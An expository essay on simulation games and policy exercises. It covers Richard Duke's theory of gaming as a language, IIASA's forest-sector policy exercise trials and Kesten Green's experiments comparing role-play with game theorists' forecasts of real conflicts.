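# Simulation games and policy exercises as tools for exploring futures

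## What simulation games are and why Richard Duke called them a language

In a simulation game, people take assigned roles, make decisions inside a simplified model of a real situation and see the consequences. Armies have played such games for more than two centuries, companies since the 1950s and city planners since the 1960s. A policy exercise, which some authors call a policy game, is a simulation game in which policymakers and experts work through future scenarios of a real policy problem.

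The Scenario Exploration System, a board game from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates how a simulation game is played. Four players act for different groups, typically policymakers, businesses and civil society organisations. According to *Paigniophobia* (Christophilopoulos, Bontoux and colleagues, 2019), each player has a long-term objective, a stock of resources that must last the whole game, and one action per round. In a scenario with a decade of closed borders and scarce research money, the player acting for business might spend her action on a joint laboratory abroad. The player acting for government could also put money into it, or save his resources for later. A "public voice" then judges what they have done, and play moves on to a more distant date. After three time horizons, the group begins again in a contrasting scenario, with the same roles and objectives.

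That turn illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A role is the person or organisation a player acts for, with that party's goals and information. A scenario describes a possible course of events, which its writers offer as plausible, not as a prediction. Rules set what players may do and, in some games, what results from their actions. The facilitator runs the game. Adjudication means deciding the outcome of players' actions. The public voice shares in this here, while other games use the facilitator's judgement, written rules, dice or some mixture. In the debriefing after play, participants discuss what happened and how it relates to the real situation.

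Games differ most in how much the designer settles in advance. The game researcher Jan Klabbers, in a chapter of Duke and Kriz's *Back to the Future of Gaming* (2014), separates rule-driven (or structured) games from free-play (or free-form) ones. In a rule-driven game, the designer sets the roles, the steps and the effects of each decision before play begins, and players choose within a fixed range. Such a game is consistent and can include a good deal of calculation. Klabbers thinks it suits problems where people agree on what they value and the relevant knowledge is available. A free-form game starts with only part of its structure, and the players make up the rest as they go. He recommends this form for disputes over values, where the parties do not even agree on what the problem is. Many later games, including Intelligence Rising on AI governance, mix the two.

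Both forms descend from the wargame. Klabbers starts the line with *Das neue Kriegsspiel*, a game of 1798 for training the Prussian army, which replaced the chess-like board of older games with actual maps. Officers learned from wargames, and staffs also used them as a technique of analysis. In 1956 the American Management Association carried the idea into business with a game that joined finance, production, sales, purchasing, research and personnel in a single model, and by the 1960s more than a hundred business games were in use. Computers helped, as did general systems theory and the mathematical theory of games. (The last is a different thing in spite of its name. A game theorist calculates what rational players would do; the organiser of a simulation game puts people in the chairs and watches.)

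### From a Lansing classroom to a theory

Richard Duke came to this tradition by accident. In the late 1950s he was teaching urban planning at Michigan State University, and planners used to working on the physical layout of neighbourhoods were struggling with the social, fiscal and political sides of a growing city. According to Liber Ludorum, a website on role-playing games, Duke and his colleague Stuart Marquis set out in 1958 to turn Lansing, Michigan, into a laboratory for studying them. By 1960 they had a great deal of information, but it was incoherent and dull to read. Duke therefore had each student play a figure in the town: the mayor, a developer, a builder, a council member, the head of a citizens' group. The students researched the material from that position and argued it in class. When Duke described the course to Richard Meier, a University of Michigan professor who had worked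 in a wartime think tank that used wargames, Meier told him that he had designed a game.

METROPOLIS, the formal version, followed in 1962–63. It placed Lansing's socioeconomic data in the city's political context. Lansing paid Duke $100 to present it to the city council. Students and council members enjoyed it, and they and Duke agreed that it improved their understanding of budget decisions and their conversations about them. The later theory has to explain why playing the game would help a council that already had the budget.

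Duke worked out his answer while confined to bed for most of a year after a scuba diving accident in Hawaii in 1972. Liber Ludorum's *Reminiscences of the Future, Part 2* (2024) describes how he wrote the common elements of games on small pieces of paper and had nurses and visitors arrange them on the hospital wall. The arrangement became the "gaming wheel", a diagram of what serious games on any subject share in purpose, structure and design. The wheel was the basis of his book *Gaming: The Future's Language* (1974).

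### The argument of the 1974 book

Duke's book opens with the complaint that ordinary people were losing control over public decisions. He named four causes: leaders reduce complex problems to false either-or choices, professionals use jargon that shuts out everyone else, people depend on technology they cannot understand, and institutions have grown so large that nobody inside them can see the whole. Citizens who object can only form small groups and "throw slingshots at the giant", which usually ends in a standoff.

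Duke had in mind problems with four features, which he and Kriz restated forty years later: a crisis that demands action, a horizon of ten to fifteen years, often more than a hundred variables that matter, and twelve to eighteen stakeholders who must reach agreement. Data and theory do not settle such a problem, so somebody has to decide. Duke called a decision a "gestalt event", and by gestalt he meant a structure so integrated that it has properties nobody could derive from its parts. A city budget is a fair example, since a cut in one department may raise costs in another and lose the votes that a third depends on. On this view, a decision maker must first understand the whole system to choose sensibly within it.

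Speech and text describe a system one piece at a time, and Duke believed that this loses the whole. He arranged forms of communication along a continuum. The primitive forms are gestures and simple signals such as semaphore. The advanced forms are conversation, lectures, written documents, mathematical and musical notation, and the arts. They convey far subtler ideas, but Duke classed them, like the primitive forms, as sequential. The integrated forms come next, starting with multimedia, such as a lecture with slides, and ending with what he called future's language, which includes flow charts, maps, architectural models and games.

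A second scale concerns who can talk to whom. In a monologue, such as a book, one sender addresses receivers who cannot reply. In a dialogue, two people take turns. A panel discussion or a question session after a talk is a sequential dialogue, with more people but still one speaker at a time. Duke's term for the far end of the scale is "multilogue", in which many people exchange views at the same time around a shared model.

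Liber Ludorum illustrates the first scale with a subway map, which has no beginning or end. A passenger starts at the station where she is standing and looks for the one she wants. After some weeks, she has a mental picture of the network that she can use to reach places she has never visited. A written description of every line, in order, would contain the same facts but be almost useless for finding her way.

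A game adds other people and a reason to talk. Duke called this reason a "pulse", meaning a problem, issue or event that the organisers introduce and all the participants must deal with at the same time. In METRO, another of his urban games, players act as the politicians, planners, land developers and educators of a medium-sized Midwestern city, while sub-models track its households, firms and budget. A pulse in a game of this kind might be a factory closure. The developer wants land rezoned, the school official sees enrolment falling, the politician is thinking about votes, and they all bargain within the same quarter of an hour. Their decisions go into the model, which produces new figures, and the next pulse builds on those. Each player sees the problem from one position and repeatedly has to deal with people who see it from another. Duke expected these encounters to give players an understanding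 of the whole, along with rules of thumb for handling it.

For this to work, several parts of a game have to be well designed. The most important is the conceptual map, an explicit description in words and graphics of the system the game represents. Duke insisted that designers finish it before they design anything else. They derive the roles from the map, and Duke liked to put three people in each role so that they would have to reason aloud with one another. An accounting system tracks the effects of players' decisions. A critique must follow play, because the links between one player's problem and another's are easy to miss in the noise of the game.

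The word "future's" in the title refers to using games to think about situations without precedent, not to a forecast that people will one day converse in games. Duke thought that sequential forms of communication mostly pass on what people already know, which may be of little help in such situations. A game lets its players build an analogy "where no prior basis for analogy exists" and try things out on it without suffering the real consequences of their mistakes.

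### A shared picture can be wrong

The argument that sequential delivery leads to fragmentary understanding is weaker than it looks. Readers of a good history of a city come away with a picture of the whole even though they read it one sentence at a time, and players also go through a game one round at a time. The subway map example shows only that maps are useful, and a map needs no players. A game, unlike a map, lets people test their questions on a model and see the results, together with others who want different things from it. Igor Mayer, who reviewed work on gaming for public policy published in the journal *Simulation & Gaming* since 1969, attributes the success of such games to something similar, their ability to combine the technical and political sides of a problem. That seems to be a better explanation of what happened in Lansing, where METROPOLIS made council members deal with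 the figures and the politics in one sitting.

Even if a game works as Duke hoped, the picture of the system that players come to share is the designer's. In a city game where new housing always brings in more tax than it costs in roads and schools, for example, the players will find this out within a few rounds, explain it to one another, and leave with a shared belief in growth. If the real city loses money on its suburbs, that belief will serve them worse than their earlier confusion. The multilogue won't correct the mistake, because all the players are questioning the same model. Duke knew that designers see reality through barriers of language, knowledge and prejudice. His safeguard was to draw the conceptual map carefully, but this helps only as far as the designer's knowledge goes.

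Klabbers, who admired Duke, raises a related worry that structured games are closed. Players are told what the problem is and only have to solve it, so other views of the problem are never considered. He also cites the game scholar Ian Bogost's point that rules can persuade, as speeches do. A player who has spent an afternoon working within a game's set of causes and effects has absorbed an argument, perhaps without noticing. Free-form games reduce these problems somewhat, because players can bring in what the designer left out. But they also leave more of the adjudication to the facilitator, whose beliefs about the world then take the place of the model.

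Klabbers judged that gestalt communication is necessary for handling complex systems but insufficient. Even "necessary" is too strong, given how many complex systems people run with reports and meetings. More importantly, he wrote that forty years after Duke's book, evaluation studies of games were still producing only anecdotes. Duke had extensive experience, and in *A Personal Perspective on the Evolution of Gaming* (2000) he counted more than 100 gaming exercises over four decades. But when he and Jac Geurts later recommended the design procedure that grew out of the theory, in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Policy Games for Strategic Management*, they supported it by saying that experienced clients and observers had found it effective and practical. People who have spent an absorbing day on a game are likely to think well of it even if its model was unsound.

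### Forecasting, teaching and discovering

Futures researchers have adopted games as a standard tool. The Millennium Project's handbook, Glenn and Gordon's *Futures Research Methodology* (2009), devotes one of its 37 chapters on methods to "Simulation and Games", by Erwin Rausch with additions from Frank Catanzaro. Other chapters cover prediction markets and Delphi, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questionnaires. In *Gaming the future*, Aguilar-Millan (2019) argues that futurists should use games more widely because designing a game and designing a futures project involve many of the same steps. This is a weak reason, since procedures that share steps can still be useful for different things.

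Christophilopoulos and colleagues cite a classification that gives games three purposes: providing information, offering first-hand experience and generating ideas. Prediction is not one of them, and Duke's theory doesn't include it either. In his theory, games serve to explore alternatives and answer "what if" questions. But others use role-play to predict, and enthusiasts easily shift from one use to another. It helps to keep three claims separate, because each needs its own kind of evidence.

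Duke's argument does not support the claim that players' decisions in a game predict what the real parties will decide, because people can understand a system very well and still choose differently from the minister whose part they are playing. A fair test of the claim would record players' decisions in conflicts whose outcome they do not know and compare them with what the real parties did. It would also include people who only read about the conflict and pick the most likely outcome, because if they do as well as the players, the game has added nothing. The test needs many conflicts, since some groups will pick the right ending by luck when only three or four are possible.

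Duke cared more about the claim that games teach. To support it, a researcher would compare players with people who spent the same hours on a lecture or a report, testing both groups before and after. The tests must measure more than knowledge of the game, because someone who has mastered METRO may not understand a real Midwestern city any better or be able to manage part of one. Klabbers thought the profession still had to address this question of whether learning transfers from games to the real world.

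Another claim is that games reveal possibilities nobody had considered. Accuracy is the wrong standard for this claim, because a possibility can be worth knowing about even if it never happens. An imaginative player's odd move that would spoil a forecast may be the most useful part of the session. The evidence has to show that the idea was new and that it came from the players rather than the designer's script. To establish that it was new, someone has to record before play begins what the participants and existing plans had already covered. One well-documented case would be enough to prove that such discovery happens. To show that games are better at it than other methods, researchers would have to give the same people equal time for an ordinary discussion and compare how many new ideas each method produced.

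## How policy exercises work and what the reported cases show

The policy exercise is a good place to look for such a case because its developers hoped it would produce policy ideas that models and expert committees miss, and they published an unusually frank account of what happened when they tried it.

### The problem Brewer set out to solve

Garry Brewer and William Clark conceived the policy exercise in 1984, at the start of a project on sustainable development at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria. The project dealt with how economic development affects the natural environment over decades and across continents. According to IIASA's *Sustainable Development*, the institute commissioned 16 essays from economists, geographers, climate specialists and others. The essays and Brewer's proposal appeared in Clark and Munn's *Sustainable Development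 of the Biosphere* (1986).

The project had to make a large body of scattered and incomplete knowledge useful for policy. Researchers usually did this by building a large computer model or convening a committee of experts. Ferenc Toth, who turned Brewer's outline into a working procedure, described the problems with such models in *Practicing the Future* (1986). During the 1970s, modellers tried to describe the world in thousands of lines of code, and they needed so much data that they often accepted figures they knew to be wrong. Officials could not follow the results. "What you cannot comprehend, you are reluctant to believe," Toth wrote, and officials do not use results they do not believe. Scientists and policymakers communicated mostly through layers of reports or in guarded public encounters.

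Brewer based the policy exercise on the free-form wargame. Policymakers and scientists would work through a scenario together, clarify their goals, invent strategies and judge those strategies by the values at stake. The exercise would help people prepare for official decisions, but no official decisions would be made in it.

In a later essay, *Inventing the future* (2007), Brewer explained why he did not simply want a better model. A predictive model assumes that whatever produced past trends will keep working in the same way. This is reasonable for the laws of physics but much less so for people, who notice a trend and act on it. Brewer preferred to stipulate a future, such as a world that is 2°C warmer in 2075. The participants describe the likely consequences, choose a more acceptable state of affairs for the same year, and work backwards to the changes that would bring it about. He also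 thought that games expose assumptions better than models do, because the players argue in plain language and criticise the whole exercise afterwards.

His point about prediction is sound, but it doesn't show that games handle human behaviour any better. Someone still has to decide how a new tax would affect timber prices, and without an equation they must rely on an expert's hunch. Nicholas Sonntag, in a commentary on Brewer's chapter, proposed combining the policy exercise with an existing technique in which experts and interested parties build a simple computer model together, largely for the discussion this requires. Toth took up the suggestion.

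*Policy Exercises* (1988) recommends this kind of exercise for problems with no single decision-making authority, many independent parties with conflicting interests, and strong influences that none of them control. Some of the relevant science should be solid but scattered, some uncertain, and some missing because no researcher realised that policymakers needed it. The paper recommends an ordinary conference for a scientific disagreement and the tools of negotiation analysis for a conflict of interests.

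### Toth's procedure

Most of the work comes before anyone plays, and Toth allowed four to ten months for it. A chairman, who should be a respected scientist, is responsible for the content, and a coordinator who knows the method handles the organisation. They recruit one expert from each of three to five disciplines and two or three people from the policy side, to form a core group of seven to ten. The first document is a problem statement, which sets out what the exercise will examine and what it should produce, so that the organisers can later judge the exercise against it. The core group then reviews existing research, works out which institutions really make policy on the subject, and drafts the scenarios. Toth suggested inviting one or two people with shocking ideas, such as science fiction writers, to help with the drafting.

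The future players take part in the preparation. They receive a loose-leaf manual in instalments beforehand, because experienced game operators had found that once players have arrived and want to start, they will not read even a six-page role description carefully. A member of the core group also interviews each player for two or three hours about the problem, the concerns of the other parties and the technical help the player would like. The group then revises the scenarios and writes to tell each player which suggestions it has adopted.

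The workshop lasts three to five days. The policymakers form one or more policy teams, depending on how far the parties they represent compete in real life. A control team, made up of most of the core group and other invited experts, does the adjudication. The facilitator keeps the discussion moving, and support staff handle the computers. The organisers divide the scenario's time span into four or five periods, and play goes through the same steps in each:

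1. Each policy team writes down its policies for the period.
2. The control team works out the consequences and updates the scenario.
3. Meanwhile, the policy teams reveal their policies to one another and make their own estimate of the consequences.
4. Both sides compare their estimates, and the control team may change its own before the next round.

The comparison in the last step is the best idea in the procedure because it shows the organisers where officials and scientists disagree about what a policy would do. Knowing this is useful even if the scenario never comes true. In many games, the players only hear the adjudicators' verdict.

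Toth proposed four types of scenario, which differ mainly in what the players know. In Type 1, players must make policy from conflicting forecasts, which change after each round. In an exercise on forests, for example, one expert might expect air pollution to ruin a fifth of the trees by 2010, while another expects little damage. Type 2 replaces the forecasts with a detailed history that has signs of coming trouble hidden in the data. Toth expected players to do much worse with it, and to learn something about the harm done by looking only at the present. In Type 3, players read a "future history" in which every decision was reasonable when it was made but the result was a crisis, which they must manage as the next generation of policymakers. In Type 4, players learn only what the crisis looks like, and must write the history that led to it, marking the points where another policy would have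 changed the outcome.

Type 4 looks the most promising for discovery because the players write the story themselves. But Toth learned little from it when he tried it with students, and he blamed their inexperience. He came to think it belonged in the preparation phase, where policymakers could use it to "order their nightmares" and the core group could learn what to put in the other scenarios.

Evaluation begins with the debriefing, in which the players discuss what happened, which other policies they could have chosen, and whether any of it is relevant to their problems at work. Toth then called for an evening at a *Heuriger*, an Austrian wine tavern, so that nobody would leave angry after days of criticism. The core group stays on to assess the exercise and decide whether to run another.

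### The first trials

Toth tested the procedure in the summer of 1986 and reported the results in *Practicing the Future. Part 2* (1988). The topic was the next thirty to fifty years of Europe's forests and the industries that depended on them. The forests seemed to be declining because of air pollution. About fifteen graduate students took part, nine of them as policymakers in teams for Eastern Europe, the Nordic countries and the rest of Western Europe. Each team had a government official, an industry representative and an environmentalist. In ten-year rounds starting in 1990, the teams could tax imported wood, lower speed limits, pay for pollution-control equipment in other regions, or do anything else they thought appropriate.

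The exercise went badly, and Toth called the havoc in the meeting room "at times embarrassing". The first scenario was a four-page overview of three possible disturbances with no data on forests or finances, and the students could not make effective policy from it. For the second, the organisers supplied about thirty pages of statistics, which nobody could absorb. Good English speakers dominated the discussions even when others knew more about the subject. The regions were too varied to manage as units, so the teams switched to three countries, Czechoslovakia, Sweden and West Germany.

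Toth considered the lack of proper indicators one of the most fundamental flaws. Players could not tell from one round to the next whether a policy had worked. Rash decisions carried no penalty, and nobody had a budget, so a team could subsidise its sawmills and clean up its power stations without giving up anything. He proposed asking participants in advance which future statistics they would look at first. The organisers would build the rest of the system around those figures and trace the effects of every policy through them, much as Duke's accounting system did. The trials had used no formal models. Toth recommended adding some to keep the scenarios consistent and speed up the updates, but he wanted experts to work alongside them because models rarely produce surprises. He also proposed making background data available on request.

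He also added two types of scenario. In one, the players repeatedly rewrite a finished future history of the same period. In the other, simulated time keeps passing while they deliberate, with five years going by in perhaps half an hour to an hour.

Toth concluded mainly that the organisers should not have cut the preparation to a short briefing, and that many more trials were needed before real policymakers took part. Designers of ordinary simulation games have a rule of testing a game ten times before calling it complete. But rehearsals are of limited use for a policy exercise, because it depends on what its particular participants know and want, and a run with substitutes reveals little about that. Toth therefore thought that organisers should warn participants in advance that the exercise may fail.

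### Five workshops and no new policies

The 1986 trials were the first of five workshops in the forest study. Duinker, Nilsson and Toth (1993) describe all five in *Testing the "Policy Exercise" in Studies of Europe's Forest Sector* and call the experience "bittersweet".

For the second workshop, the organisers invited a single policymaker, a former president of a Swedish forest-products firm who had also headed the national forest service. He ran his old company through two decades of the scenario. The organisers were delighted that his decisions were specific and realistic, whereas the students' had been vague. But they noticed that the firm might do well in the scenario however many of Europe's trees died, so he was solving his company's problem rather than theirs.

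The third workshop, with two analysts from the secretariat of an international timber committee, was too rushed. The organisers wrote most of the scenario on a train the day before, and the discussion never got beyond generalities. The fourth went much better. About fifteen final-year forestry students in Uppsala had researched their roles for a week, and they met both in country teams and with their counterparts from other countries. They mainly complained that they could not see how their decisions had led to the results in the updated scenario. This counts against Brewer's claim that games expose their assumptions. Three analysts had updated the scenario while the students were out of the room, relying on assumptions they had not written down. The students would have found it easier to inspect a computer model.

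Eight experts took part in the last workshop. Most were members of the study's advisory committee, and only two were policymakers. The organisers asked them to say what they thought policymakers in a given region and sector would do, rather than to play roles. As a result, the exercise became a series of forecasts about other people's decisions instead of a game in which participants made their own, and nobody could check the forecasts. It ended after two of the three planned rounds, partly because the participants were tiring of the format.

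Duinker and colleagues call this workshop an "unqualified success" as a test of the method. Their first reaction to its content was that there was "nothing new under the sun", because they had seen all the policy messages before. They had hoped for lessons that an ordinary workshop or a simulation model would probably not have produced, but they had "no forest-policy insights to report".

This is weak evidence that policy exercises cannot discover anything. Many of the players were students, the forest models were not ready, and support for the work ran out before the full exercise took place. But it is more informative than most praise of the method, because the organisers knew the field well enough to recognise a new idea and had good reason to announce one. They later decided that workshops should be expected to yield only raw material for later analysis, not policy lessons. They may be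 right, but almost any meeting of experts produces raw material, so it is hard to see what would count as failure by that standard.

Critics at IIASA argued that policy exercises favour talkative people, native English speakers and a North American view of policy, and that they take up too much of analysts' time. Duinker and colleagues replied that ambitious goals take time and that good design and facilitation easily deal with the biases. The language bias is harder to deal with than this reply suggests. The Uppsala workshop avoided it because the students could discuss policy in Swedish, but an exercise for policymakers from all over Europe does not have that option.

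### Cases that designers report themselves

Most published cases are more positive. Duke and Geurts, whose 2004 book brought the policy exercise to strategic management, build each game for a particular client. Their design process draws heavily on Duke's 1974 book, and they divide a game's elements into content, structure and process. They recommend games for giving a group an overview of a whole system, letting it practise management techniques, building team spirit and trying out better ways of working together. These claims are mostly about learning and cooperation. In a passage published in Rozenberg Quarterly (2011), they also regret that journals on policy and strategy contain little about successful games. The journals may have neglected the subject, or few successes may have been documented well enough to convince an outsider.

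Duke and Geurts present their own cases as examples of organisations that "successfully dealt with" strategic problems by using the method. Readers can learn from such cases how a game fits into an organisation's work, but not how often games help, because an organisation that played a game and then made a bad decision would not be included. The designers are also judging their own product, and the clients who praise it have paid for it. The forest study is unusual in this literature because its organisers published a disappointing result.

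Even if a policy exercise succeeded, it would be hard to show that the game was the reason. In Toth's procedure, months of interviews, reviews and scenario writing come before a few days of play. If the participants then make a better decision, the improvement may be due entirely to the preparation, and an ordinary meeting afterward might have worked just as well. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group that had the same preparation but no game, which the forest study lacked.

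The problem grows when the decision comes long after the game. Brewer, for instance, argues that Cold War crisis games were useful and cites decisions such as putting missiles in submarines and fitting nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use, but he does not trace any of these decisions to a particular game. Military planners had other reasons to worry about unauthorised launches, and without a record of what they thought before and after playing, the list shows only that the games and the decisions date from the same period.

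Edward Parson raised a more basic doubt in his 1996 chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?". As summarised in A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), he considered four uses of simulation games: experiments, instruction of decision makers, creativity and insight, and the integration of knowledge. He found games unsuitable for most experiments, mainly because organisers cannot easily repeat them under controlled conditions. Suppose a team in the forest exercise taxes imported wood and the forests recover. The recovery may have resulted from the tax, the other teams' policies or a guess by the control team. A second run with new players would differ in too many ways to show which. Parson's objection leaves the other uses open, but it means that a single run cannot show which policy works.

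Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that studies wargames, also say that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain why players made the choices they did. They think the best games control for bias and produce results that hold outside the game, but that most games fall short on one or the other. They recommend looking for patterns across many games. This would reduce the effect of chance events in a single session, but not of a mistake that all the games share, such as a wrong assumption about how an adversary thinks.

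Case reports are still good evidence of how much time and how many people an exercise takes. They are especially useful for learning how exercises fail, since organisers have little reason to invent failures. Planners can learn from the forest study that players need budgets and a few well-chosen indicators, and that updating a scenario properly can take until late at night.

Organisers could also use a case to show that a game produced a new idea, if they kept the right records. Toth's procedure already provides most of them. Before the workshop, interviewers record what each participant believes about the problem, and during play the teams put their proposals in writing. If the interviewers also asked which policies each person had already considered, the organisers could compare the answers with the written proposals and identify those that were new to every participant.

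## Experiments that test whether role-play improves forecasts and learning

Forecasting is easier to test than discovery because real conflicts end, and a researcher can then count the correct predictions. Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, did this in a series of experiments. His role-plays lasted about an hour, so he could repeat them with new players. Parson thought organisers of simulation games could seldom do this under controlled conditions.

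### How Green compared the methods

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, and usually changed the names. In one, Artists' Protest, Dutch artists occupied a museum to make the government support artists who could not sell their work. In another, Distribution Channel, the manufacturer Philco asked a supermarket chain to help sell its appliances by giving shoppers a discount linked to their grocery bills. Participants received a short description of the conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one the parties actually made.

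Some participants, mostly students, read the material and picked the most likely decision, a method known as unaided judgement. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 sent back forecasts. The role-players, again mostly students, each read a role and then the description, met the other side and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Their decision counted as the forecast. If time ran out, they wrote down what they thought would have happened. Green later called this role-play method simulated interaction.

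Averaged over the six conflicts, 64 percent of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37 percent for the game theorists and 28 percent for unaided judgement. Random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one. Over the resulting eight conflicts, role-players scored 62 percent, while game theorists and unaided judges both scored 31 percent, barely above the 28 percent expected from guessing.

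The averages hide large differences between conflicts. The table gives percentages of correct forecasts, using the 2005 figures except where it says otherwise.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Distribution Channel | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Water Dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
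| Nurses Dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Panalba (2002 only) | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Average of six conflicts (2002) | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |
| Average of eight conflicts (2005) | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Green also expressed the gain as an error reduction, the share of one method's mistakes that another method avoids. In the Distribution Channel conflict, game theorists were wrong 77 percent of the time and role-players 25 percent, an error reduction of 68 percent. The average reduction over the eight conflicts was 47 percent.

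Role-players beat game theorists in all eight cases. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this happening would be about 1 in 256. When Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, the median guess was higher for game theorists (50 percent) than for student role-players (40 percent).

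### Acting a role and thinking about it

Considering a conflict from each party's side doesn't seem to be enough to explain why role-players forecast better. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to think through how each party would see the situation before they made a forecast. Over nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, scored 31 percent and 103 second-year students scored 33 percent, while groups who acted out the same conflicts scored 60 percent. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* also reports that experts' unaided forecasts were little better than those of novices.

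Older experiments by other researchers point the same way. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes how Mixon had 30 people act as subjects in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells the subject to give another person electric shocks. In the role-play 80 percent obeyed to the end, compared with 65 percent in the original experiment. Psychology students whom Milgram asked to predict the result expected one percent. In a study by Kerr and colleagues, about half of the mock jurors thought the defendant guilty before they deliberated, but none of the mock juries convicted. Among juries that believed their verdict would count, one in twelve convicted.

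In both cases people behaved in a way that they would have had trouble predicting just by thinking about the situation. This seems to be the main reason role-play works. Someone who only reads about the situation has to guess the first offer and each reply that follows, and a mistake at any step spoils the rest. Role-players make the offers and replies themselves, so they don't have to guess the sequence.

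### Why Panalba disappeared

Panalba was the one conflict in which game theorists outscored role-players. Players act as directors of the drug company Upjohn after a group of medical scientists has unanimously advised taking one of its drugs off the market. The real board kept selling the drug and fought the ban by legal and political means. Armstrong ran the role-play with 83 boards in twelve countries. Of these, 76 percent chose the same course as the real board, and none withdrew the drug. When he asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, two percent chose the company's course.

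Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that Panalba did not belong in the comparison because nobody plays the regulator or the patients, so the directors never meet an opponent. Green accepted this and left it out in 2005, since he wanted to compare ways of forecasting conflicts in which the parties interact.

Armstrong's reason for excluding Panalba is reasonable, but he proposed the exclusion after the game theorists had done well on it, and he had counted it towards role-play's average in his own 2001 chapter. The exclusion makes little difference to the comparison. With Panalba added back to the eight later conflicts, game theorists would average about 37 percent and role-players about 63 percent.

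### Why one run is not enough

With an average accuracy of 62 percent, a single role-play is wrong almost four times in ten. Green therefore also used the most common decision across all runs of each conflict as a pooled forecast. This forecast was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while pooling the game theorists' forecasts was correct in only three.

Pooling works when the right decision is more likely than any other single decision, even if it isn't very likely. Suppose each run has a 60 percent chance of ending in the right decision and a 20 percent chance of ending in each of two wrong ones. In ten independent runs, the right decision will be the most common result about 86 percent of the time. In Telco Takeover, a battle over a regional telephone company, only 40 percent of the runs ended in the right decision, but the wrong decisions were scattered enough for the pooled forecast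 to be right.

When players lean towards a wrong answer, more sessions only make the organiser more confident in it. In Artists' Protest, the government actually gave in to the artists, whereas role-players most often reached a similar but different decision. More sessions would not correct for a misleading description either, because every group reads it. Armstrong advises running about ten sessions, five with each of two descriptions, and more if the results differ greatly.

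The spread of results across role-plays is also useful. Armstrong and a fellow editor once renegotiated their journal's contract with its publisher. He was confident that the two sides would agree, but they did not. When he later had groups role-play the negotiation, 42 percent failed to reach agreement, whereas only 12 percent of the people who gave an opinion had expected this. Agreement was still more likely, but a negotiator who knew of a 42 percent risk would have prepared for it. A single role-play that ended in agreement would not have revealed that risk.

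A policy exercise is hard to treat as a forecast because Toth's procedure takes months to prepare and produces only one or perhaps two runs with the people it was designed for. Green's method is much cheaper. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours for writing the description.

### The objections

Commenting on the 2002 experiment in the same journal, Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. In response, Green looked for studies in which game theorists had made predictions about real conflicts, and chose three new cases of similar types: a pay grievance, the telephone takeover and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26 percent on the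 earlier five conflicts to 39 percent on the new ones, compared with 63 percent for role-players.

That reply is fair, but it rests on a small sample, since only seven or eight game theorists forecast each new conflict. They did very well on the water dispute and got the takeover entirely wrong, so their average accuracy is a poor guide to which types of conflict they forecast well. Green acknowledged that formal analysis might forecast some conflicts better than role-play.

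A bigger difficulty is that the experiments may hardly have tested game theory. In 2002, five economics students rated the game theorists' accounts of how they had reached their forecasts. On a scale from zero to ten, the ratings averaged 2.6 for evidence of game-theoretic knowledge and 2.2 for applying it. Green later conceded that he had no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model. He had defined game theory from the start as "what game theorists do when faced with practical forecasting problems". By that definition the result is valid, and it is useful to a manager deciding whether to consult a game theorist, but it doesn't show that a carefully built model of the takeover would have failed.

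Gary Bolton argued that role-play depends on game theory because a designer needs the theory to set up the roles, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the debate. This is hard to reconcile with how the descriptions were written. Their writers used newspaper and magazine reports, a television documentary and conversations with negotiators. They had to know who the parties were and what they wanted, but a good reporter can learn that without game theory.

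George Wright agreed that game theory has little to offer for one-off conflicts, but was more interested in why students did so well. According to the same summary, he proposed that everyone has experience of quarrels and bargains, but that people see how this experience applies to an unfamiliar case only when they are absorbed in a role. The later finding that thinking about roles hardly helps fits his idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody can work out a long exchange of moves alone.

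In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied to the commentators that none of their concerns threatened his conclusion. He added that if game theory cannot forecast, its other uses may be ill founded too. Like Armstrong before him, he invited its advocates to repeat the research. Three years later Green knew of no such comparison except his own and Armstrong's, and the two of them also conducted the 2011 study. Independent replication matters because Armstrong's earlier sessions supplied most of the role-play results in the 2002 paper, and both men expected role-play to forecast better.

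Research on roles in other forecasting groups is no substitute for experiments on role-play. *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy* describes an experiment in which groups with formal roles adjusted a model's forecasts and strongly tended to favour optimistic figures. But those groups were estimating a number and had no opponent to negotiate with.

### Where the results apply

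Armstrong recommends role-play for forecasting when a few parties, ideally two, are in conflict, the situation involves a large change, and there are few similar cases to learn from. His evidence for keeping the number of parties small comes from mock conventions that students at Washington and Lee University began holding in 1908 to predict whom the party out of office would nominate for US president. Participants acted for states, interest groups and politicians. Between 1936, when opinion polls became available, and 1984, the conventions and the polls each picked the right candidate eight times out of twelve.

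Armstrong is not strict about who plays each role, since the little evidence available suggests that students behave much like the people they represent. He is less sure whether to tell players to act as they themselves would in the situation or as they think the real person would. The two instructions can lead to different outcomes, so he suggests running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results diverge.

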